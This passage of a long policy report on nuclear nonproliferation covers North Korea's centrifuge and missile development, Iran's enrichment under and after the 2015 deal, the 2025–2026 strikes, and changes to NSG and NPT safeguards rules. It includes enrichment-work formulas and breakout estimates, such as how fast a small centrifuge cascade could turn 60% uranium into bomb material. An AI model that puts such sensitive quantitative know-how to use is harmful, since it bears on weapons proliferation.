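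A comparable effect on the weapons is hard to find. Reviewing Hecker's book in *Book Review*, Sigal and von Hippel (2023) write that sanctions did little to curb North Korea's advances. When President Obama took office in 2009, North Korea had enough plutonium for about five primitive bombs and could not deliver them by missile. When he left, it had material for about 25. Together with Hecker's estimate of 50 for 2021, these figures imply that the arsenal grew by two or three weapons a year under Obama and about six a year afterwards, a period that included the toughest sanctions. These are rough estimates, and North Korea might have built even faster with more money, but a government that puts weapons first can shift the losses onto the rest of the country.

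The trade sanctions gave other governments something to bargain with. When Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to close key parts of the Yongbyon complex, and his foreign minister said North Korea wanted relief from the sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump held out for complete denuclearization first, and the meeting ended without a deal. The offer was far from disarmament, because North Korea also had enrichment outside Yongbyon, but it was more than the years of export controls had obtained.

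### Making centrifuges at home

In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 working centrifuges. He was astonished, because he and his co-authors had written that summer that the country was not technically ready to enrich uranium beyond laboratory scale. His hosts said the plant made low-enriched uranium and had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. A plant of that size could instead produce about 40 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for roughly two bombs.

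Joshua Pollack, an arms control analyst, and R. Scott Kemp, whose history of centrifuge programmes showed how little such machines require, tried to find out where the equipment came from. They could not visit the factories, so they read what North Korea published. The technical literature was too large to search in full, Kemp told MIT News, so they used propaganda, the leaders' travel schedules and official awards to workers to choose a handful of factories, then looked for technical reports and patents connected with those factories.

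They presented their results in Seoul in September 2013. The Star Tribune reported their finding that North Korea was learning, or had already learned, to make vacuum pumps, frequency inverters, magnetic bearings, uranium hexafluoride gas and maraging steel, the very strong steel used in centrifuge rotors. Pollack thought the know-how was in place by 2009 at the latest. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. experts* adds that he had seen reports of large purchases of centrifuge parts in the early 2000s and very few afterwards.

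In *North Korean Flow-Forming Lathes*, Pollack published state media pictures of machines that roll metal into the thin-walled tubes a rotor needs. The first, from a machine-tool plant in 2006, looked like a prototype. Two more, photographed at a munitions factory in 2009 and 2013, seemed more advanced. Pollack warned that he could not show that any of them had made rotors, since such machines also make weapon parts. Kemp was also cautious, saying that some of the work had reached industrial scale but some might never have left the laboratory.

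David Albright and Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA inspector, thought the conclusion was "likely incorrect, or at least overstated", according to AFP's *US think tank disputes N.Korea nuclear progress report* (2013). Albright's institute had learned that North Korea had recently imported computer-controlled machine tools from China, which it would hardly have needed if it made equally good ones. They also thought one of the photographed lathes looked European. According to The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013), they added that nobody knew how much material North Korea had stored before controls tightened.

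Heinonen (2020), in *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity*, strengthens the point about stocks by citing Albright's estimate that purchases around 2002 and 2003 could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges, four to six times the number in the hall that Hecker saw. A country with that many parts in stock could stop buying for years without making its own. Albright traced further purchases in 2010 and early 2016 but found none of maraging steel, which every rotor of this type requires, so North Korea either made the steel or bought it without being detected. By 2020 Heinonen thought that North Korea was probably relying more and more on its own industry, perhaps with weaker materials that would slow enrichment.

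The disagreement matters much more for intelligence than for production, because even an imported lathe can make rotors for years. Outsiders had judged the size of the programme largely by counting what it bought, and Pollack pointed out that if North Korea no longer imported the goods, "we can't catch them in the act". Governments would have trouble telling how fast enrichment was growing or where the plants were. Under a disarmament agreement, inspectors could check the plants that North Korea declared but could not compare the total with a record of purchases. Albright and Heinonen wanted stricter controls, with China's cooperation, while Kemp favoured preparing to negotiate. The two recommendations are compatible, but fewer imports make it harder to know whether controls are working.

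Outsiders could see so little that they disagreed about the purpose of a building near Pyongyang. Albright (2018), in *Revisiting Kangsong*, identified it as a suspected secret enrichment plant. Heinonen disagreed in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), though he still expected a second enrichment plant to exist somewhere. The IAEA's director general has since described the site as an undeclared enrichment facility, but his inspectors have never been inside.

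### From copied Scuds to solid fuel

North Korea's missile programme began with a few Soviet Scud missiles obtained from Egypt around 1980. The usual account is that its engineers took these apart, copied them and scaled the design up into the Nodong, with a range of more than 1,000 km. Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (2012) explains why analysts had begun to doubt this account. In 2010 North Korea displayed the Musudan, apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile, and one analysis concluded that even its Scuds and Nodongs had depended on Russian supplies and technology. If that is right, Russia was either breaking the MTCR's rules after it joined in 1995 or failing to enforce them.

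North Korea had a Soviet design for the Musudan but still struggled to produce a working missile. It tested the Musudan repeatedly in 2016, and nearly every flight failed. It then switched to a different engine and in 2017 flew two types of liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile. Some analysts traced this engine to another Soviet model, while American intelligence officials thought North Korea could build engines itself. Foreign technology had probably saved North Korea years of work, but by then no supplier could stop the programme.

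The next step was solid fuel, which crews do not have to load before launch, so a missile can leave a tunnel and fire within minutes. North Korea first flew a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-18, in April 2023 and a larger one, the Hwasong-19, in October 2024. It launched both almost straight up to land them in nearby waters, so outsiders cannot be sure that their warheads would survive re-entry on a normal path to the United States.

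North Korea builds these missiles partly from foreign components. In early 2024 Conflict Armament Research, a British organization, examined a shorter-range North Korean missile that Russia had fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, most of them from companies based in the United States. Over three quarters of the parts with readable dates were made between 2021 and 2023, well after the UN embargo began. Such chips are sold almost everywhere, so efforts to deny North Korea these parts no longer worked.

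North Korea also earned money by selling Scuds or Nodongs, and the means to make them, to Iran, Pakistan, Syria, Libya and others. In June 1999 Indian customs officers searched the *Ku Wol San*, a North Korean freighter carrying sugar. As Ellis recounts, they found 148 crates labelled as water purification machinery that contained machine tools, missile parts and Scud blueprints. Ellis thought the cargo was bound for Pakistan, though later press reports pointed to Libya. In December 2002 Spanish sailors stopped another ship carrying 15 Scuds to Yemen, hidden under cement. The United States let it go because no international law then forbade the sale.

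North Korea's missile exports had fallen sharply since the early 1990s. Karp cites Pollack's assessment that export controls and the interception of ships contributed to the decline, but that a shortage of buyers mattered more. Several former customers had made peace with the West or learned to build missiles themselves. North Korea also apparently supplied uranium hexafluoride to Libya, and from 2001 it helped Syria build a plutonium reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007 before it could start operating. Hecker and his co-authors complain that nobody penalised North Korea for either.

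### After the expert panel

Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine and became North Korea's best customer in decades. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts, which had begun to report on their arms trade, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force, but the Security Council no longer has its own investigators. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to do similar work. It can publish evidence but has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

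The team's first report, in May 2025, said that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and millions of artillery rounds. It said Russia had supplied air defence equipment and, in eight months of 2024, more than a million barrels of refined fuel, at least double the annual limit. Russia had also shared data from missile strikes in Ukraine, which helped North Korea improve its missiles' guidance. The two governments signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korean troops fought for Russia that winter. Public evidence that Russia has helped with warheads or intercontinental missiles is much weaker. The fuel and money matter regardless, because they make up for trade lost to sanctions.

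North Korea has grown less secretive about enrichment. In September 2024 it published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, and it released more the following January. The Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities* concludes from the images and official statements that the country appears to be expanding its capacity. The claim that it is installing better centrifuges cannot be checked from pictures. The IAEA reported in 2025 that North Korea was putting up another building at Yongbyon that resembled the plant near Pyongyang.

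The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. South Korea's unification minister said in September that year that the North might have up to 2,000 kg of highly enriched uranium and four enrichment sites. At 20 kg per weapon, that uranium alone would be enough for 100 bombs.

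## Iran: a capped programme, then air strikes

Iran joined the NPT in 1970, under the Shah, and has neither left the treaty nor tested a weapon. The Shah's government planned about twenty power reactors and easily found suppliers. The United States supplied a research reactor in Tehran, and the West German company Kraftwerk Union began building two power reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, in 1975. Iran also lent about $1 billion for Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and took a stake entitling it to a tenth of the output.

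### Refused deals and a copied centrifuge

The government that took power in the 1979 revolution halted most of this work. It decided to resume it during the 1980s, but by then most of the sellers would no longer deal with Iran. Kraftwerk Union would not return to Bushehr, which Iraq had bombed repeatedly, and France would not deliver enriched uranium from Eurodif. The United States had stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran reactor, so Iran bought some from Argentina. American pressure then ended further Argentine sales and an Indian offer of a research reactor. In 1997 it also ended Chinese help with a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, which Iran went on to build from the Chinese plans. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish one reactor at Bushehr, which began supplying electricity in 2011, but the United States persuaded Russia not to sell Iran centrifuges as well.

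Iranian officials cite this history as proof that they can't rely on foreigners for fuel. Eurodif gives them a real grievance, but it is a weak explanation for the centrifuge programme. Iran turned to A. Q. Khan's network in 1987, when it had no working power reactor to fuel, and it hid the work from inspectors for about fifteen years. The Bushehr reactor ran on Russian fuel when it opened. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized bomb programme until 2003, as the Associated Press noted in Newsday (2025).

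An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in early 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to stop enriching and, in December, began imposing sanctions.

Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, was a copy of one of Khan's machines. It broke down often and did less than one separative work unit a year. A computer worm called Stuxnet, probably the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand IR-1s in 2009 and 2010. Iran kept building, and by late 2013 it had installed about 18,000 of them.

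Export controls did more to slow the IR-2m, the model that followed the IR-1. The IR-2m enriches uranium several times as fast, but its rotor needs high-strength carbon fibre and maraging steel. Both are on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Dual-Use List, and Iran struggled to buy enough of either. By late 2013 it had installed only about a thousand IR-2ms. Many analysts blamed shortages of material, though design problems probably contributed. By 2025 Iran had several thousand IR-2ms and other advanced centrifuges, so the controls had only delayed them by some years.

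A failed fuel deal also pushed Iran to enrich further. In 2009 the Tehran reactor was running out of fuel, which contains uranium enriched to just under 20%. The United States, France and Russia offered to arrange more if Iran first sent most of its low-enriched uranium abroad. The two sides could not agree on the order of the exchange, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20% itself. Enriching uranium to that level takes nearly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

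### Missiles from North Korea, then from home

During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran came under missile attack and had few missiles to fire back. It obtained Scuds from Libya and then from North Korea, neither of which belonged to the MTCR. The Shahab-3, Iran's version of North Korea's Nodong, first flew in 1998 and has a range of about 1,300 km. China helped Iran with solid propellant in the 1990s. In 2008 Iran tested the Sejjil, a two-stage solid-fuel missile that can reach about 2,000 km, and a few months later it put a satellite into orbit on its own rocket.

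Iran long kept its missiles within a self-imposed range limit of about 2,000 km. The reason was probably more political than a shortage of parts, and Stimson Center's *Iranians debate whether it's time to develop nuclear weapons* describes officials considering a longer range even before the 2025 strikes. Iran still imports some ingredients. In early 2025 it reportedly received about 1,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate by ship from China, enough of a chemical it can turn into the oxidizer for solid fuel. Governments can slow production by stopping such shipments, but Iran can make the missiles itself. It fired more than 500 at Israel in twelve days in June 2025.

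### What the 2015 deal limited

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the first round of cuts.

| Subject | Before | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
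| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104 IR-1s, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | About 20%, until an interim deal in November 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | Roughly 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain | Operating | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |
| Purchases of listed nuclear goods | Banned under UN sanctions | Case-by-case approval | 10 years |
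| Production of centrifuge rotors | No regular monitoring | IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | No regular monitoring | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Iran also removed the core of a nearly finished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year.

American officials wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. They put it at two to three months before the deal and about a year under it. The standard formula for enrichment work gives similar results. For uranium with a share x of uranium-235, the value function is

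V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

To turn a quantity F of feed into a quantity P of product and a quantity W of waste, a plant must do work equal to

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

where p, w and f are the uranium-235 shares in the product, the waste and the feed. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, which means about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Before the deal Iran had tonnes of low-enriched uranium to start from, so it needed only about 1,500 separative work units to finish the job. The 10,000 or so IR-1s that it was running could do about 9,000 a year, which gives two months.

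The 300 kg limit applied to uranium hexafluoride gas, and that much gas enriched to 3.67% holds only about 7 kg of uranium-235. Iran would therefore have had to make most of the material for a bomb from natural uranium. That would have taken about 4,400 separative work units, and 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could do roughly 4,600 a year, so Iran would have needed just under twelve months. The small stockpile added more to that time than the reduction in centrifuges did.

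A year's warning helps only if inspectors detect the breakout. They had daily access to Natanz and kept surplus centrifuges under seal. They could also ask to visit undeclared sites, and if Iran objected, the dispute had to be settled within 24 days. Monitoring uranium ore and centrifuge rotors made a secret plant harder to build, because Iran would also have had to hide a source of uranium and a rotor workshop.

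The deal replaced the UN ban on nuclear sales to Iran with a monitored purchasing channel. When a company wanted to sell Iran an item on the suppliers' lists, its government sent a proposal to the Security Council, and a working group of the deal's parties reviewed it. Any such purchase outside the channel violated the deal, whatever the goods were for. Governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first three years, perhaps because companies feared American sanctions.

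### What inspectors confirmed and what stayed in dispute

From January 2016 until the middle of 2019, the IAEA reported every quarter that Iran was within its limits on centrifuges, enrichment and uranium. Iran slightly exceeded the heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected the excess. It had already shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia. The Trump administration, which disliked the deal, told Congress twice in 2017 that Iran was complying.

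Inspectors had much less success investigating Iran's past nuclear work. The IAEA's board closed its inquiry into Iran's old weapons work in December 2015, although Iran had not answered every question. Israeli agents stole an archive of that work from Tehran in 2018, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Iran did not explain the traces to the agency's satisfaction, and the board found it in non-compliance over them on 12 June 2025, as Reuters reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, published in The Straits Times.

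The main dispute was over the expiry dates. Critics said that Iran could wait ten years, install better centrifuges and become a threshold state without breaking the deal. President Obama conceded in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years. His supporters replied that inspections and Iran's promise not to build a bomb would outlast the limits, and that a later government could negotiate an extension. The critics were right about the dates, but Iran exceeded the caps on enrichment and stocks in 2019, after the United States had left the deal. Those caps would have lasted until about 2031, and the cap on centrifuges until January 2026.

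The deal did not cover missiles. An earlier Security Council resolution had forbidden Iran to work on missiles "capable" of carrying nuclear weapons. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, only "called upon" Iran not to work on missiles "designed to be capable" of carrying them, and that provision lapsed in October 2023. Iran said it had designed none of its missiles for that purpose and kept testing them. Adding missiles to the talks would have made them harder, since Iran regarded its missiles as its main defence, and Russia and China had little interest in the subject.

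### From the American exit to 60% enrichment

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In an account published by AGSI, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, recalls advising his superiors to withdraw as well, because the other five powers could not carry out the deal without the Americans. Iran stayed in and kept to the limits for another year while the Europeans looked for ways to trade with it. They found very few, because European companies could not risk losing the American market.

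| Date | What Iran did | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed the 300 kg and 3.67% limits | The United States tried to end all Iranian oil exports |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% again | The killing of a leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections | A parliamentary deadline for lifting sanctions |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60% | Sabotage at Natanz |
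| June 2022 | Removed IAEA cameras | Criticism from the IAEA's board |

Iran presented most of these steps as responses to what others had done. It would probably have wanted better centrifuges anyway, but under the deal it would have lost its oil sales if it had installed them early. The American exit removed most of the benefits that Iran would forgo (B in the decision rule), so Iran had less reason to hold back. Talks with the Biden administration nearly restored the deal in 2022 but then failed.

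The IAEA estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's standard. Enriching enough of it to weapon grade for one bomb would have taken only about 60 separative work units, and American officials by then estimated breakout time at a week or two. Building a usable weapon would probably have taken several months to a year.

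### The June 2025 strikes and the return of UN sanctions

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's vote on non-compliance. It hit Natanz and Isfahan and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers attacked Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, which was too deep for Israeli bombs. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council the same day that craters were visible at Fordow but that nobody could yet judge the damage underground, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. At Isfahan, the strikes had apparently hit the entrances to tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium.

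After a ceasefire on 24 June, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to Iran International, the law gave the Supreme National Security Council control over inspectors' access. Grossi told the IAEA board that by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025), but *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025) reported that Iran kept them out of the three bombed plants.

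Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. The deal's designers had made it veto-proof by having the sanctions return 30 days after a party complained unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote that any permanent member could veto. The three governments complained on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, and the sanctions returned a month later.

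Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions returned. They called the European move legally and procedurally invalid, Rudaw reported, and China's representative told the Security Council that the resolution ended on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished considering the matter (United Nations' *Non-proliferation*). Snapback therefore worked as a legal device but was much less effective at cutting Iran off from suppliers, because China and Russia, the two it most needs, say they have no UN sanctions to enforce.

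### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump said he had to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although he had claimed that strikes the previous June had destroyed the programme. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave other reasons, including that Iran was building missiles and drones as a conventional "shield" for its nuclear work (NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*).

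Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June. Inspectors' visits to the enrichment sites were a key part of it, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026). The two sides then fell out over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the memorandum stalled, and fighting has broken out intermittently since July, according to CNC TV Granma's *Irán alerta que responderá a los lugares desde los cuales es atacado*. The promised inspections of the enrichment sites have not happened.

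Inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that shows where each batch of material is. Once the record breaks, they have to find the material, measure it and compare it with what Iran says happened in between. Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, told the Security Council in July that this continuity had been lost since the February attacks (UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). For centrifuges it broke in 2021, when Iran ended the monitoring of rotor production, so outsiders don't know how many machines it may have in storage.

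The position in November 2026 was as follows.

| Subject | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| The three enrichment plants | Destroyed or badly damaged; inspectors have not been back |
| 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60% | Not verified since June 2025; the IAEA believes more than 200 kg is at one site |
| A further enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran announced it just before the June 2025 war; the IAEA has never inspected it |
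| Bushehr power reactor | Inspectors visited on 12–15 September 2026 |
| Diversion to weapons | The IAEA can't conclude that none has taken place |

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed. Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", while President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China hold vetoes on the council (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)).

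Iran has since added conditions for inspections. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran, in correspondence the IAEA summarized on 13 November, said inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency would first have to condemn the strikes. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* reports that Iran will discuss the bombed sites only within a final agreement, and only after the United States has taken practical steps to lift sanctions.

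### How far the strikes set Iran back

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged facilities. Tulsi Gabbard, then the American intelligence director, had written earlier in the year that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. So Iran's known enrichment had apparently stopped for sixteen months. Neither sanctions nor the 2015 deal had stopped it, though Iran did pause for about two years after 2003, during negotiations. The strikes also destroyed equipment at Isfahan for turning uranium gas into the metal needed for a bomb, and the dead scientists will be hard to replace.

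But this evidence comes largely from satellites and covers the places that the attackers already knew about. A government that wanted to enrich in secret would be unlikely to use the ruined site at Natanz. It would also need very little equipment. A single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, among Iran's better models, might do about 1,000 units of enrichment work a year. If Iran fed it with the 60% uranium, it could finish the material for one bomb in roughly three weeks. Iran would first have to recover the uranium without satellites or informants noticing, and after enriching it would have to turn it into a weapon. These are serious obstacles, but nobody can say how long they would delay Iran.

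Under the 2015 deal, Iran kept a working enrichment plant but sent almost all of its enriched uranium abroad while inspectors watched. The strikes wrecked the plants but may have left most of the 60% uranium in the country, with nobody counting it. That uranium mattered more than the plants because most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade had already been done.

The strikes only partly explain the loss of inspection. Just before they began, Grossi complained that Iran's lack of cooperation was preventing proper checks (UN News, *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, 2025). But inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow and measure the stockpile, which is why the IAEA can put it at exactly 440.9 kg on the day the bombing started.

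### The debate over leaving the NPT

The wars also strengthened the case inside Iran for building a bomb. Some politicians already wanted one. Ahmad Bakhshayesh, a member of parliament's national security committee, said in September 2025 that he had always supported building it, because Iran had "already paid the costs" (Iran International). A year later such views had moved much closer to the centre of power. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat who opposes building a bomb, describes the change in an article published in Persian as Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*. In September 2026 thirty-two former officials called for immediate withdrawal from the NPT, and one legislator wanted a nuclear test as soon as possible. By October, according to another legislator, members had signed ten withdrawal proposals. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts,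 the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged a review of defence doctrine and NPT membership, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы*.

Mousavian sets out their argument fairly. Iran accepted more inspection than almost any other country. In 2024, the IAEA carried out 682 inspections in countries without an Additional Protocol in force, the agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and 493 of them were in Iran. Iran still suffered sanctions, assassinations and bombing. North Korea left the treaty and built weapons, and nobody has bombed it since. Trump told a rally in September that if Iran had possessed a nuclear weapon, he would have treated its leader with respect. *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (von Hippel and Mousavian, 2026) says that any country facing Trump's threat of 7 April to destroy Iran's "civilization"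 would want a deterrent of its own. In the decision rule, the attacks raised the expected punishment for building a bomb, but they also raised V, the bomb's value to Iran.

Mousavian still thinks a bomb would be a mistake, for practical reasons. A few warheads are not a deterrent until they can survive a first strike and reach their targets. Foreign intelligence has penetrated Iran's nuclear programme, and its missiles can't reach the United States. North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery while it worked on its bomb, whereas Iran would be exposed to an enemy air force that has already attacked it twice. The most dangerous period would be between the decision to build a bomb and the first usable weapons. Leaving the NPT would reveal that decision to Iran's enemies, because Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

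That may be why Iran keeps threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty but hasn't done so. Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the IAEA, told DW that the threat is more useful to Tehran as diplomatic leverage than as a policy. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said Iran might leave if military action against it resumes. On 23 November the foreign ministry said that Iran was still a member and had made no decision on leaving (Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026)). A week later the ministry's spokesman was still insisting that the war and the American naval blockade end before any nuclear talks, according to El Balad's *بقائي*.

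A group of academics has sent parliament a bill under which Iran would leave the NPT automatically, without a vote, if anyone attacked its nuclear sites again (ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی*). The group's head said that members of parliament find it hard to meet and vote after an air raid.

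## How the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed in response

The NPT's text has not changed since 1968. An amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Governments have instead tightened the rules around the treaty after each nonproliferation failure.

### Iraq and the rules of 1992

The NSG issued its guidelines in 1978 but did not meet again until 1991, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017). In between, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated case by case. They shared intelligence on South Africa's bomb programme and pursued a West German exporter who was using false papers to send Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan. The Soviet government also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water in lots just under the 1,000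 kg threshold for controls.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT party with full-scope safeguards, had been secretly trying to enrich uranium. The NSG's 1992 Dual-Use List covered the kinds of machine tools and materials Iraq had bought, often from companies in NSG countries.

In 1992, the suppliers made full-scope safeguards a condition for buying Trigger List goods. Until then, a state could buy a reactor from some suppliers by putting only that reactor under safeguards. Canada and the United States already demanded more, but others didn't, so Argentina and Brazil could play suppliers off against one another, according to Wavell Room's *Challenges and Opportunities for the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The group could adopt the condition only once all its members belonged to the NPT, and France, the last, joined that year.

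Iraq would have met this condition, because it already had full-scope safeguards. The rule applied mainly to India, Pakistan and Israel. It could keep them from importing power reactors and fuel, but not from building weapons, because by then all three could make bomb material themselves.

The rule's influence on other states is hard to judge. Argentina and Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards in December 1991, a few months before the NSG required them, and both later joined the NPT. They may have anticipated the rule, but they had also recently replaced military governments with civilian ones and ended much of their rivalry. The NSG's documents don't show why the two countries accepted safeguards.

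### What the Additional Protocol lets inspectors see

Iraq did some of its secret work at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Under a standard safeguards agreement, inspectors mostly checked declared material at agreed points and had no routine access to other buildings on the site. The agency could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, as it did in North Korea in February 1993. A month later, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

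The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must tell the agency about its uranium mines, its exports of Trigger List equipment and its research on the fuel cycle, even research that uses no nuclear material. It must also report factories that make centrifuge parts, which is especially useful when a country makes its own centrifuges, because customs records would show little. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take swabs that can reveal microscopic traces of enriched uranium.

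More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but adopting one is voluntary. Iran applied its protocol provisionally for about two years from late 2003 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it. North Korea and Pakistan have none, and India has a much more limited version that doesn't open its military plants to inspectors.

The May 2026 Review Conference, which the NPT's parties hold every five years, considered stronger wording on the subject. Its first draft called the protocol and full-scope safeguards together the "enhanced verification standard" for states that had accepted both. Later drafts omitted the phrase. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post comparing the drafts, argues that the omission was regrettable and that every non-nuclear-weapon state should adopt both. But the phrase applied only to states that had already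 done so, so keeping it would not have given inspectors any more access.

### Export laws for every country

The Malaysian factory and the Dubai trading companies that A. Q. Khan's network used were outside the NSG's reach, and Malaysia had no export law that covered centrifuge parts. In April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind all UN members. The resolution therefore also applied to countries that had joined neither the NPT nor the NSG.

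The resolution requires governments to outlaw trafficking in weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors and to control exports of related goods. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. Hibbs reports that some countries outside the NSG now want a say in its lists because they use the lists to meet their obligations.

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone who isn't acting under a state's lawful authority. Its central ban therefore doesn't cover a government that buys parts for its own bomb programme, or one that sells a reactor to another government, as North Korea did with Syria. A Security Council committee collects reports on what each country has done to carry out the resolution, but it cannot punish a country that has done little.

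### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

The Khan affair also led the NSG to reconsider sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Its original guidelines called only for restraint by exporters. In 2011, after years of argument, members agreed that a buyer must belong to the NPT and comply with its safeguards agreement, among other conditions. They also agreed that sellers should try to deliver enrichment plants in a form the buyer can't copy.

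Many members wanted to require an Additional Protocol as well, but the final rule also accepts a regional inspection system, such as the one Argentina and Brazil share.

Under the rule, France refused to sell India enrichment equipment because India is not an NPT party. India had run its own centrifuges for decades, so the refusal could deny it better equipment but could not stop it from enriching uranium. India has told other suppliers that it would try to reverse the rule if it joined the group. Pakistan, North Korea and Iran also make centrifuges without buying plants from NSG members. The rule is more useful against a newcomer that wants to buy a ready-made plant.

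### A permanent treaty and three failed conferences

The NPT initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. To win over the Arab states, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and for Israel to accept full-scope safeguards. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, calls the resolution an essential part of the bargain and notes that Israel still has not complied. The extension meant that the non-nuclear-weapon states could no longer let the treaty lapse if others broke their promises, though they could still complain at the Review Conferences.

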